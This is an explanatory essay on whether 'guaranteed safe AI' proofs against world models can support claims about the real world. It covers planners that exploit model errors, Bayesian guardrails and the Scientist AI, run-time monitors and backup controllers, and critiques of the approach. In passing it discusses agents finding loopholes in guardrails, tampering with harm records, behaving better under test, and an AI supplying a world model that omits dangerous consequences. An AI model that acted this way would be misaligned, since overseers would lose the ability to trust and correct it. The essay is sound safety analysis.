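| Settings to choose from | Average estimate for the chosen setting | True margin | Chance that the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 cm | 10 cm | 50% |
| 2 | 11.00 cm | 10 cm | 75% |
| 4 | 11.75 cm | 10 cm | 94% |
| 10 | 12.00 cm | 10 cm | 99.9% |

When the planner chooses among ten settings, the error on its choice is nearly always the largest overestimate the model can make. Testing the model on randomly chosen settings would still show an average error of zero. A worst-case bound of 2 cm avoids this problem because it applies to every setting the planner could pick. Subtracting it from the estimate of 12 cm leaves 10 cm, so the verifier correctly refuses.

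Rare errors can matter even more. Suppose a model wrongly shows one route in 1,000 as a safe shortcut, faster than any real route. Testing the model on random routes would give an error rate of about 0.1%. But a planner that searches 1,000 independent routes for the fastest has a 63% chance of finding at least one false shortcut, and if it finds any, it will choose one.

Statisticians call this optimism about the selected option the *winner's curse*. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between picking the best option and estimating how good it is. Picking the option with the highest estimate may still be sensible, even though that estimate is too high. In the tank example, the planner's choice was as good as any other. But a safety guarantee is a claim about the margin, which was estimated incorrectly.

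A second, independent model would remove the bias in the tank example, because its errors would be unrelated to the planner's choice. This works only if the second model has no systematic error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that two models trained on separate data can share the same bias. Methods that prevent overfitting pull both models' estimates towards zero where data are scarce, and a policy can concentrate on those cases.

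They illustrated this with the problem of assigning refugees to cities to improve their chances of finding work. They built a simulation in which no assignment could do better than a random one, and applied a published method that uses a predictive model both to choose the assignments and to estimate the benefit. The method estimated gains of about 60%, in the same range as the published estimates of 22% to 75%. In their survey of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, all but two relied on a model to estimate the benefit.

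### Exploitation in learned world models

Researchers who train agents inside learned simulators call this problem *model exploitation*. *RENEW* (2026) describes a policy that finds transitions the model misestimates and uses them to earn high simulated rewards that it can't earn in reality.

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner moving a cube with a robot arm chose some grasps that missed the cube because its world model predicted they would attach it to the arm anyway. Better search could not help, because the fault was in the model. The researchers retrained the model on the planner's failures, which raised the score in one difficult setting from 66.6% to 84.8%. They don't know when the problem will recur, and this repair requires the system to fail first.

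Other remedies limit the planner's search. *Back on Track* (2026) keeps the planner near actions in the data, which reduces but does not eliminate exploitation of model errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on one simple task, probably because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. Exploitation is not inevitable, but its absence on one task does not establish a bound for another.

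*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. If policies can change their behaviour over time without restriction, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. The paper proves a similar result for other large sets of policies, but finds no general guarantee for small ones.

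This definition is strict because it counts a reversed preference even when the two policies differ by a negligible amount, so the theorem doesn't show that exploitation will cause serious harm. The paper also studies a relaxed definition that ignores small losses, and uses Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma to derive a horizon within which a planner avoids larger ones. That guarantee again requires a bound on the model's error at every state and action, which average accuracy doesn't provide.

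### When average accuracy is enough

Average accuracy can be sufficient if the policy is fixed in advance, conditions stay the same and people can tolerate individual failures. Suppose each run of a fixed policy causes a loss between 0 and 1. After N independent runs, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the true average loss exceeds the measured one by at most

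√(ln 20 / 2N).

For 10,000 runs, the allowance for sampling error is 0.012. It doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so it is the same for a pendulum and a hospital. Choosing from a short list of policies is also acceptable if the analysis accounts for the choice. With 100 policies and 10,000 runs of each, the allowance rises only to 0.020 and covers whichever policy someone picks from the list.

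These figures are measurements of what the policies do, not a model's predictions. For decisions about people, Bastani and colleagues recommend data from randomly assigned treatments. An analyst can evaluate a new policy on the people who happened to receive the treatment it would have chosen. This requires data that was not used to design the policy, and it works poorly when there are very many possible actions, because few recorded decisions will match the policy's choices.

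Weather forecasting comes close to meeting the three conditions. Forecasters check their predictions against reality every day, and the forecasts do not affect the storms. The climate is changing, but Alet and colleagues retrained their model for each test year on data through the end of the previous year. Forecasters can also combine models whose errors differ. Adding WeatherNext Cyclones to the average of models that the National Hurricane Center uses improved track forecasts by 28% and intensity forecasts by 6%. Alet and colleagues note that the physics-based models still contribute substantially to the intensity forecasts.

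A planner that searches through millions of plans does not have a fixed policy in this sense, and its actions can lead to conditions different from those in which the model was tested. Even for a fixed policy, a low average loss is weak evidence against rare catastrophes. If a loss of 1 means a disaster, a policy with no losses in 10,000 runs could, by the bound above, still cause a disaster in up to about 1.2% of runs. The sharper rule for failure-free runs lowers this limit to about 0.03%, or one disaster in 3,300 runs.

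## How guaranteed safe AI proposals account for error in the world model

A planner that searches widely tends to find plans that exploit errors in its model, so a simulator that is accurate on average is not enough for a safety argument. Dalrymple and colleagues, along with other researchers, suggest several ways to account for uncertainty about the model in the proof, each of which strengthens a different step between the data and the safety claim.

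### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if engineers managed to build it:

| Level | What describes the world |
|---|---|
| 0 | No model; the training data and the design of the AI system contain unstated assumptions |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from, for example, the scientific literature |
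| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | No model; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Level 5 suits claims about a device's own behaviour. A proof that a valve controller never sends a setting above 5 needs only the controller's code and the assumption that its hardware works. Nobody can prove at this level that the tank never overflows, because that claim is false in some possible worlds, such as one where a pipe bursts.

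A neural ODE fitted to recordings is a level 1 model, and so are most of the latent world models that roboticists use. At level 2, a learning system would propose many equations for the tank and give each a weight. An engineer could then check that the textbook equation, 1.5 − √x, gets a reasonable share of the weight. If it doesn't, the learning has gone wrong, but passing this check gives the engineer no information about effects that no textbook describes.

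Every construction method that Dalrymple and colleagues propose leads to a level between 2 and 5. They expect hand-written models to reach level 4 or 5. Language models could write *probabilistic programs*, which are simulations that include random choices, and these would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Bayesian learning would reach level 2, or level 4 if the model passes further checks. A level 0 system contains nothing a verifier could use, and a level 1 black box is hard to reconcile with their wish for a model that people can understand.

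Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that one system can mix levels, with level 5 for its sensors and weaker models for its dealings with people. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, co-authors Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber describe guarantees of limited scope. Goldhaber gives the example of an AI system that makes plans for power infrastructure, with a calculated chance, such as one in a million, that a plan goes outside its permitted tolerances.

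### Sound abstraction

Abate and colleagues use neural abstractions, which are simpler models, in place of equations that are hard to verify directly. Such a model is a *sound abstraction* if it allows every behavior that the equations allow.

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition has three parts: a set of abstract states, a relation that links each detailed state to one or more abstract states, and a rule for how abstract states change. For any detailed state, translating it into abstract states and then applying the abstract rule must give at least all the possibilities that result from letting the detailed system take one step and then translating. The definition also covers rules with probabilities.

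The water tank with F(x) = 1.5 − √x and a rim at 2.3 shows how this works. Divide the levels into three bands and calculate where the water can be one time unit later:

| Band | Water level now | Level one time unit later | Bands the abstract rule must allow next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0 to 1.5 | 1.40 to 1.73 | Low or middle |
| Middle | 1.5 to 2.0 | 1.73 to 2.07 | Middle or high |
| High | 2.0 to 2.3 | 2.07 to 2.29 | High |

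No band leads to an overflow. The level always moves steadily towards 2.25, so it can't pass the rim between two steps either. The three rows cover infinitely many water levels, and a person can check them by hand.

The abstraction also allows the tank to stay in the low band forever, which the real equation forbids. The proof about overflowing still holds, but nobody can use the three bands to prove that the tank ever fills.

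Sound abstraction guarantees that a safety proof for a model small enough to verify also holds for the detailed model it simplifies. Nath and colleagues had only statistical evidence for a similar inference, because their encoder could discard a thin cable without anyone noticing. Sound abstraction does not guarantee that the proof holds for the real tank. If the net inflow is really 1.55 − √x, water at a level of 2.3 keeps rising and the last row of the table is wrong.

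### Physical laws and purpose-built hardware

At level 4, the detailed model is fundamental physics. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, since effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would also have to require the system to stay within those domains.

If this worked, it would remove the need for a smoothness assumption and the huge samples that go with it. However, the laws of physics don't determine how wide a particular tank's outlet is or whether a stone has blocked it. An engineer has to measure such facts or prove safety for every value they might have.

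The computation is also daunting, since even a litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore combine approximate models in layers, as scientists do when they describe fluids in terms of molecules, molecules in terms of atoms, and atoms in terms of elementary particles, and each layer would need its own proof of soundness. They call the immense complexity of producing and verifying such models one of the main challenges. The Singapore Consensus (2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, also says that adequate world models remain hard to construct.

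Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), two of Dalrymple's co-authors, rely on physics in a more limited way. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the plan, engineers would build simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals any failure or tampering. They would then combine these parts into larger systems and use the proofs for the parts to prove properties of the whole. The hardware matters because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips they ran on.

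With this approach, engineers build part of the world to match the model. An engineer designing the tank can choose an outlet that never clogs, or add an overflow pipe. How closely the tank matches the model then depends on manufacturing and inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues list products that might be feasible soon, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that stop working after a set time or outside a set area, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

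For the DNA synthesiser, a proof can establish that the machine rejects every sequence on a list, but not that the list includes every dangerous one.

### Sets of possible behaviour

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to understand, and they note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose *nondeterminism*, where the world model lists the things each person might do without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds whichever of these things people do. This is family safety applied to a set of behaviours instead of a set of vector fields.

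Suppose a pedestrian stands two metres from a car's lane and may step straight into the road at any moment. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Ignoring its length and reaction time, it avoids a collision if it can either stop before reaching the pedestrian or pass before the pedestrian gets to the lane. At speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, and a pedestrian moving at speed s needs 2/s seconds to reach the lane. One of the two options is always available if v is at most 20/s:

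| Fastest movement the model allows | Highest car speed with a proof of safety |
|---|---|
| Walking, 1.5 m/s | 48 km/h |
| Jogging, 3 m/s | 24 km/h |
| Sprinting, 8 m/s | 9 km/h |
| Any speed | 0 km/h |

Every row is a valid proof about the pedestrians it covers. The widest set needs no assumption about pedestrians, but the car cannot move under it. If the pedestrian stands ten centimetres from the lane instead of two metres, even the walking model limits the car to about 2 km/h. Drivers keep moving in real traffic because they assume that people at the kerb usually stay there. An engineer who wants a useful car therefore has to exclude some things that a pedestrian could physically do, and someone has to justify excluding them, much as the tank's engineer had to justify a Lipschitz constant.

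The problem is worse for an AI system that talks to people. If the world model allows every possible reaction to a message, then every message has some allowed reaction that leads to harm, and the verifier has to reject every message. Evidence about how readers usually react could rule out some reactions, but a persuasive system may change how readers react.

A guarantee proved for the model therefore also holds for the true system if the set is wide enough, but using sets does not help determine how wide that is.

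### Bounding harm with a plausible worst case

A Bayesian learner gives each theory of the world a weight. A theory's *prior* weight is its weight before any data arrive. Its *posterior* weight is the prior multiplied by the probability of the observed data under that theory, rescaled so that all the posterior weights add up to 1.

Yoshua Bengio, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, has developed this idea in the most detail. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) examines whether posterior weights on candidate theories can bound the probability of harm under the true theory when nobody knows which theory is true. Assuming the true theory is among the candidates, a majority vote gives the wrong answer if that theory is in the minority. The most pessimistic theory's estimate of harm is always at least as high as the true theory's, but relying on it may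 rule out every action. The proposed method therefore uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

Suppose an engineer wants to open the tank's inlet fully and has four theories about the outlet pipe:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.60 | 1% |
| Slightly narrowed | 0.30 | 5% |
| Half blocked | 0.08 | 40% |
| Nearly blocked | 0.02 | 90% |

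The weighted average probability of overflow is 7.1%. The plausible worst case depends on a chosen number α between 0 and 1. With the theories ranked from heaviest to lightest, a theory is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With α = 0.1, only the first two theories qualify and the worst case is 5%, which is lower than the average. With α = 0.05, the half-blocked pipe also qualifies and the worst case is 40%. With α = 0.01, all four qualify and the worst case is 90%.

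The theorem requires α to be less than δ × p, where p is the prior weight of the true theory and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory remains in the plausible set at every moment and the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound.

The proof uses the fact that, if the data come from the true theory, the inverse of that theory's weight does not rise on average as data arrive. This inverse starts at 1/p, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δ × p) is at most δ. If it never does, the theory's weight stays above δ × p, and therefore above α. The combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory passes the test.

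If the engineer gave the four theories equal prior weights of 0.25 and wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.0125, which makes the bound 90%. A guardrail that rejects any action with more than a 10% chance of harm would stop the engineer from opening the inlet, while one that used the average would allow it.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound, which divides the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability by δ × p. Here that gives 0.032/0.0125, or 2.56, which is above 1 and so places no limit on a probability. For independent samples, they prove that the theory with the largest such product eventually gives a valid bound without the division, but they don't show how much data this takes.

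The bound based on the plausible set holds for all actions at once, even when the data depend on the agent's earlier actions. Average accuracy gives no such guarantee. If the true theory is in the set and the guardrail computes the bound exactly, a planner that searches millions of actions will not find one whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

### The weight on the true theory

The theorem requires p to be greater than zero, so the true theory has to be on the list. This requirement replaces the regularity premise. The two tanks described earlier, one smooth and one with spikes between the measured levels, agreed at all 21 of those levels, so noise-free measurements there don't change the ratio of their weights. If the spiked tank starts with one-hundredth of the total weight, it keeps that share, and a guardrail with α below 0.01 still accounts for it. This is better than choosing one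 Lipschitz constant and discarding the alternatives. But if the engineer never listed a spiked tank, the guardrail doesn't account for it.

A longer list of theories is more likely to include the truth, but it leaves less weight for each theory. Suppose the prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. A theory that takes 100 bits, or about 12 typed characters, then has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, and 95% confidence requires an α of about 4 × 10⁻³². With an α that small, the plausible set would include theories that the data have almost ruled out, and some of them are likely to predict disaster from almost any action. A theory of a hospital would take far more than 100 bits and so require an even smaller α.

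If the true theory is not on the list and the samples are independent, the posterior concentrates on the listed theories closest to it in relative entropy. Because relative entropy is an average over the data, the posterior can concentrate on a theory that is badly wrong about a rare event, as the weather model trained without strong cyclones was.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which of them add to its average reward. The agent starts with 1,024 theories about which features are on the list, all with equal prior weight. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends; otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 pulls. The most rewarding levers are also the most likely to cause an explosion, so pursuing reward increases the agent's risk.

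In 10,000 episodes per setting, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. Guardrails with intermediate values of α performed much like one that used the average harm probability. For levers with a true risk of 50%, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated the risk. The theorem requires α below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence, which is at the cautious end of the range.

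Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted any pull with a risk of up to 10%, because 25 pulls at that risk have a 93% chance of causing an explosion. Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk of a long series of them. The experiment measured how much caution reduced performance, but it didn't test the assumption that the true theory is among the candidates or the difficulty of the calculation, because the true theory was always one of the 1,024 and the computer could check them all.

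Bengio and colleagues include two relevant questions among their open problems. The first is whether bounds can be found that need only partial theories. They hope so, since this might avoid the requirement that a single listed theory be correct about everything. The second is how to make sure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the posterior weights, which they expect neural networks to estimate. Such loopholes would let the agent exploit model errors, which the exact theorem rules out.

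The method also offers some protection against errors in the safety specification. Under one theory, a label may mean that harm occurred, while under another it means that the system recorded harm. The two theories make the same predictions until the recording system fails, so data from before then can't distinguish them. A small enough α keeps both in the plausible set. If the true theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

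### Scientist AI

Bengio launched the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). LawZero's main project is the Scientist AI, a system that predicts without pursuing goals. LawZero expects it to provide guardrails for AI agents.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety argument for a predictor that estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset. The dataset separates facts from reports, so "the inspector wrote that the outlet is clear" does not count as "the outlet is clear". Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer.

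Before releasing an answer, separate code uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. The code withholds the answer if the increase reaches a chosen threshold. For example, an answer that raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% would score about 2.3.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the odds of the harm too far despite this check. It groups all possible predictors into bands of similar training loss. The chance is at most C × R, where R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

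These numbers are only illustrative. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards such coordination. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

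If its assumptions hold, the theorem deals with a serious weakness of any learned world model, that it might mislead people in pursuit of hidden goals. It doesn't establish that an honest model is accurate. Bengio and colleagues measure danger with the posterior, not the true probabilities, and they call it "a separate, credible question" whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. They also exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If no record in the dataset mentions a blocked outlet, a perfectly honest predictor may approve opening the inlet, and the tank may overflow even though the theorem holds.

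The 2026 guardrail also uses the posterior average, with a safety margin, in place of the most pessimistic plausible theory. In the outlet pipe example, it starts from 7.1% instead of 90%. This makes the system more useful, but the guardrail no longer has the 2024 guarantee about the true probability of harm.

The Scientist AI judges safety each time it runs. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI", which would produce a program or device together with a safety proof, and tools that use no AI would check the proof before anyone used the product. A check made in advance has to cover every situation the product may meet, whereas a run-time guardrail has to judge only one action in one situation. *AI and World Models* acknowledges that both approaches depend on a world model.

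### Monitors and backup controllers

Any of these models may still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues call for run-time monitors to look for signs of this. If the monitors find any, the system shuts down or hands over to a backup controller. In their example of a self-driving car, switching the controller off at speed would be unsafe, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state. The backup has to meet fewer safety rules, under weaker assumptions about the road.

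A monitor can catch some of the errors that a proof misses. In the tank example, the engineer believed that the model's error was at most 0.01, but it was really 0.05. Starting from level 2, the model predicts a level of 2.03 after one time unit, so if the engineer were right, the true level would be between 2.02 and 2.04. A level sensor would instead read 2.07, revealing the mistake almost four time units before the water reaches the rim at 2.2, which is plenty of time to close the inlet.

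Other errors give no warning. Suppose the rim is at 2.3 and an undocumented float switch opens a second inlet at 2.24. Every reading agrees with the model until the switch trips. The water then rises the remaining 0.06 in about 0.12 time units. If the sensor reports once per time unit, or the inlet valve takes longer than 0.12 time units to close, the tank overflows. A backup that closes only the first inlet fails no matter how fast it acts, because its simpler model also omits the second inlet.

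A monitor, like Cao and Bansal's filter, helps only if the error shows up in something it measures, and early enough for the backup to act. For a car or a tank, engineers can often estimate how soon an error would show up and how long the backup needs. When the first sign of an error is irreversible harm, as with the release of a new pathogen, a monitor can only report the harm after it has happened.

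Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest limiting how long an AI system may run before someone verifies it again. Each proof then covers a shorter horizon and starts from a freshly measured state, so trajectory error has less time to grow. The chance that an event missing from the model will occur still accumulates across periods. Ten consecutive periods of 100 steps have the same guarantee against such events as one run of 1,000 steps, unless the checks in between improve the model.

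Backups and expiry dates rely on there being a safe state to fall back on. Bengio and colleagues make the same assumption when they treat withholding an answer as the cautious choice, though they note that situations where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis. A car can stop at the roadside, but a hospital that depends on an AI system for its schedules still has patients to treat when the monitor switches that system off, and the staff would need a working alternative that they had practised using.

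## Whether a guarantee relative to a model can support claims about the world

Monitors, backup controllers and large sets of candidate models all reduce the harm that a wrong world model can cause, but people still have to judge whether the model covers what will happen. The small systems give reasons to doubt that anyone can make this judgement well for a hospital or an economy.

### The argument from small systems

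1. A proof about a model supports a claim about the real system only if people can bound the model's error wherever the real system goes.
2. If the model comes from data, that bound depends on a premise the data cannot confirm, such as a Lipschitz constant or a list of theories that includes the true one.
3. Even when the premise is true, the guarantee weakens as the number of variables and the horizon grow, unless people know more about the system's structure or a controller keeps correcting its course.
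4. The ambitious versions of guaranteed safe AI need models with far more variables and far longer horizons than those of the small systems.
5. Their guarantees will therefore be weaker than the wording suggests.

How much this conclusion weakens a safety claim depends on how the claim is worded. Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee as holding "with respect to the world model". Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that however intelligent an AI system is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". An opinion piece in Defense One (2025) went further, claiming that a proven system will behave as intended in all conditions, "even the ones not yet imagined". A proof covers an unimagined condition only if the model happens to allow for it, and the tank with the undocumented float switch overflowed because its model did not.

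Suppose a verifier proves that the risk of disaster is at most one in a million if the world behaves as modeled, and auditors put the chance of a serious omission in the model at 1%. The total risk is then at most the sum of the two, about 1%. A better proof that lowered the one-in-a-million figure to one in a billion would barely change this bound, but a better model that halved the chance of a serious omission would nearly halve it.

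### An older dispute about verified programs

Philosophers and computer scientists argued about the first premise decades before neural ODEs existed. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith observed that a proof of correctness connects a program to its specification, which describes the world through a model, but no proof connects the model to the world. His example was a false alarm in 1960, when an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack after picking up echoes from the rising Moon. The designers had not allowed for these echoes, so the program could have met its specification and still raised the alarm. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer argued that mathematicians can prove things about a program as an abstract object, but only experience can show that a physical machine running it behaves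 as the mathematics requires. The article drew angry letters from computer scientists who thought it misrepresented their work.

### Systems that people build to match a model

Fetzer's gap has proved fairly narrow in practice. A program's text is exact and complete, and chip makers work hard to make a processor behave like its logic diagram. Someone who verifies a program is like a tank engineer who already has the true equation, so the second premise, about models that come from data, hardly applies.

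Verified software has a good record. DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid researchers to secure a quadcopter's flight software with mathematical proofs, and according to Defense One, expert teams then failed to break into it. Ammann (2026) reports in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* that verified components from the same DARPA programme also withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

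Such proofs used to be too expensive for all but a few projects, but AI has made them much cheaper. Tom Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one formal-methods specialist used many AI agents to build a verified stack, from application software down to the chip. Earlier verified stacks took teams of experts years to build.

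Even for computer hardware, a proof covers only what the model includes. Omohundro, who defends formal methods, gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses certain memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells. In the digital model, accessing one cell never alters another, so a program can carry out the attack without breaking any rule of the model. Attackers have used it to extract cryptographic keys. Omohundro proposes extending the model to include the memory's electrical behaviour, so that one could prove which access patterns are dangerous. This is feasible because people design memory chips and can measure them one at a time, which nobody can do for an economy.

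### Coarse models and narrow claims

The third premise, that guarantees weaken with dimension and horizon, holds for proofs that follow a system's path. Omohundro points out that simulating a system is only one way to prove something about it. For a mass on a frictionless spring, one can prove that the total energy never changes, which bounds the motion for all time.

The pendulum allows a similar proof. Define its energy as

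E = ½v² + k(1 − cos θ).

By the pendulum's equation, E changes at a rate of −αv², which is never positive because friction only removes energy. If the pendulum starts at rest at 1 radian, E starts at k(1 − cos 1) and can't rise above that. Since ½v² is never negative, cos θ can't fall below cos 1, so the angle always stays within 1 radian.

The energy proof holds for any positive k and any friction, so the engineer doesn't need to measure either. By comparison, Gronwall's bound with a model error of 0.01 allowed the predicted angle to be wrong by 220 radians after ten time units. The energy proof assumes that nothing pushes the pendulum, and someone pushing it in time with its swing would soon move it past 1 radian. But the engineer can prevent this by putting the pendulum in a locked case, which is easier than establishing a Lipschitz constant.

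A narrow specification can do the same for a much larger system. Omohundro suggests that DNA synthesisers should make only sequences that carry a cryptographic signature from a governing body. The proof then needs a model of the machine and its keys, but not of human biology. Someone still has to decide which sequences are harmless, but a committee of biologists can refuse to sign any it does not understand.

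This answers the argument when the claim is about what a device will or won't do. A claim such as "this AI system will not cause a disaster" is harder to defend, because its truth depends on everything the system's outputs affect.

### Bodies, brains and conversations

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) mainly criticizes such broad claims. One example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that bugs would not make the lander's onboard software fail. They proved nothing about the descent itself, or about what would happen if a transistor in the computer was defective. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

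Dickson doubts that anyone could model the remaining risks when the hazard involves living things. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data on the starting state. Google scientists have mapped about one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1,400 terabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce about 1.4 billion terabytes.

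A commenter on Dickson's post objects that these figures concern a proposal nobody made. Simulating whole bodies would show whether an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues proposed narrower measures, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The commenter grants that the post criticises Tegmark and Omohundro's boldest claims "somewhat reasonably", but complains that it treats the other proposals as the same. Omohundro likewise describes the aim as securing infrastructure against attacks by AI systems.

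The commenter is right about the synthesiser. Full simulation is one extreme, and the energy proof shows how much a verifier can sometimes leave out. But Dalrymple and colleagues also hope to cover AI systems that deal directly with people and the economy, and Dickson's chatbot example applies to those. A chatbot's reply may end up in a political speech, on social media or in a private email, so nobody can say in advance whose mind the model should describe. A true statement can also mislead when repeated out of context, and it is hard to think of a property of the text alone that would rule this out. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not merely practical.

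Another commenter shows that the difficulty does not depend on biology or psychology, since it arises even when everything involved is software with exact rules. A programmer can prove that a program does only what its specification allows. But proving that the program never sets off an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet would require a model of all those servers, including their bugs, so that proof is out of reach.

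In reply to Dickson's general point about the sciences, Omohundro argues that known physics already predicts everything in ordinary life to high accuracy. That physics covers every phenomenon at energies below 10¹¹ electronvolts, and breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10. Critics answer that nobody has derived from it how water freezes, and that in practice engineers measure materials directly and build in large margins to cover effects they can't model. Both sides may be right, since Dalrymple and colleagues also count proving the layers between fundamental physics and engineering practice among the main challenges.

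Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications. The forecast about proofs now looks understated, given 180 million lines of machine-written proofs. Ammann similarly says that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme Ammann directs is therefore developing tools to help people audit them.

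### Moving the problem into the model

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, raises a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. With a world model, Hatfield-Dodds says, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because the proponents now have to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time listing the threats and asking directly why each one would or wouldn't be a problem.

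Verifying an AI system against a world model shifts part of the problem to judging the model, which can be worthwhile if the model is easier to judge than the system. Experts who have agreed on one model of how fast pedestrians move can use it for every car, and they can understand it, unlike the weights of the network that drives the car. This helps little when the model is as hard to judge as the behaviour it describes. In the DNA case, Hatfield-Dodds says, biologists don't know what about 40% of the RNA in humans does, so the experts would be auditing a model of something they don't understand.

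Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that developers can avoid the problem by using AI only to write verified tools. If a user repeatedly asks a tool which action a robot should take next and sends each answer to the robot, the tool has become an agent. A proof about the tool's code doesn't cover what the robot does. Hatfield-Dodds still wants formal verification to be used alongside other safety methods.

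### Every method relies on beliefs about the world

Dalrymple and colleagues' general reply to complaints about world models is that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world. Testers assume that their inputs resemble those the system will meet later, and that the system doesn't recognise a test and behave better during it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. An advantage of a world model is that its assumptions are explicit, so people can examine them.

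The reply is correct that testing also needs assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions behind a proof are safer. A test uses the real system, so it can reveal a hazard nobody has thought of if the hazard occurs during the test. A proof covers situations nobody has tried, but only if the model describes them correctly. For example, raising the water to 2.3 once will reveal the float switch, while verifying a model that omits the switch will not.

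This is a reason to use both proofs and tests. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two safeguards fail independently, each with probability 1/n, both fail with probability 1/n². If the proof and the tests each had a 1% chance of missing a disaster, independently, the chance that both missed it would be 1 in 10,000. But the failures are often not independent, because people tend to test for the hazards they know about and put the same hazards in their models. A single gap in their knowledge can then make both miss the same disaster.

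### Whether a dangerous AI system implies a usable model

Their other general reply is that if an AI system is dangerous, accurate world models are possible. The earlier example of feedback control weakened that inference, but suppose some AI system does plan with an accurate model.

A verifier may have no access to an AI system's world model, because the model may exist only as patterns in the weights of a neural network. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a few billion weights far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The system could write its model out as a program that a verifier can read, but people would then have to audit a model supplied by the system they are trying to check. If that system had dangerous aims, it could leave out the consequences that matter most. Experts might catch an omission in a model of a tank, but in a model of a national economy they would be looking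 for one missing link among millions.

Even a faithful copy might not be accurate about everything a safety proof requires. A system can carry out a dangerous plan with good predictions about that plan alone, but a verifier needs good predictions about every plan it might approve. For example, a saboteur who wants the tank to overflow only has to know that plugging the outlet will do it, while the engineer has to know all the ways it could overflow.

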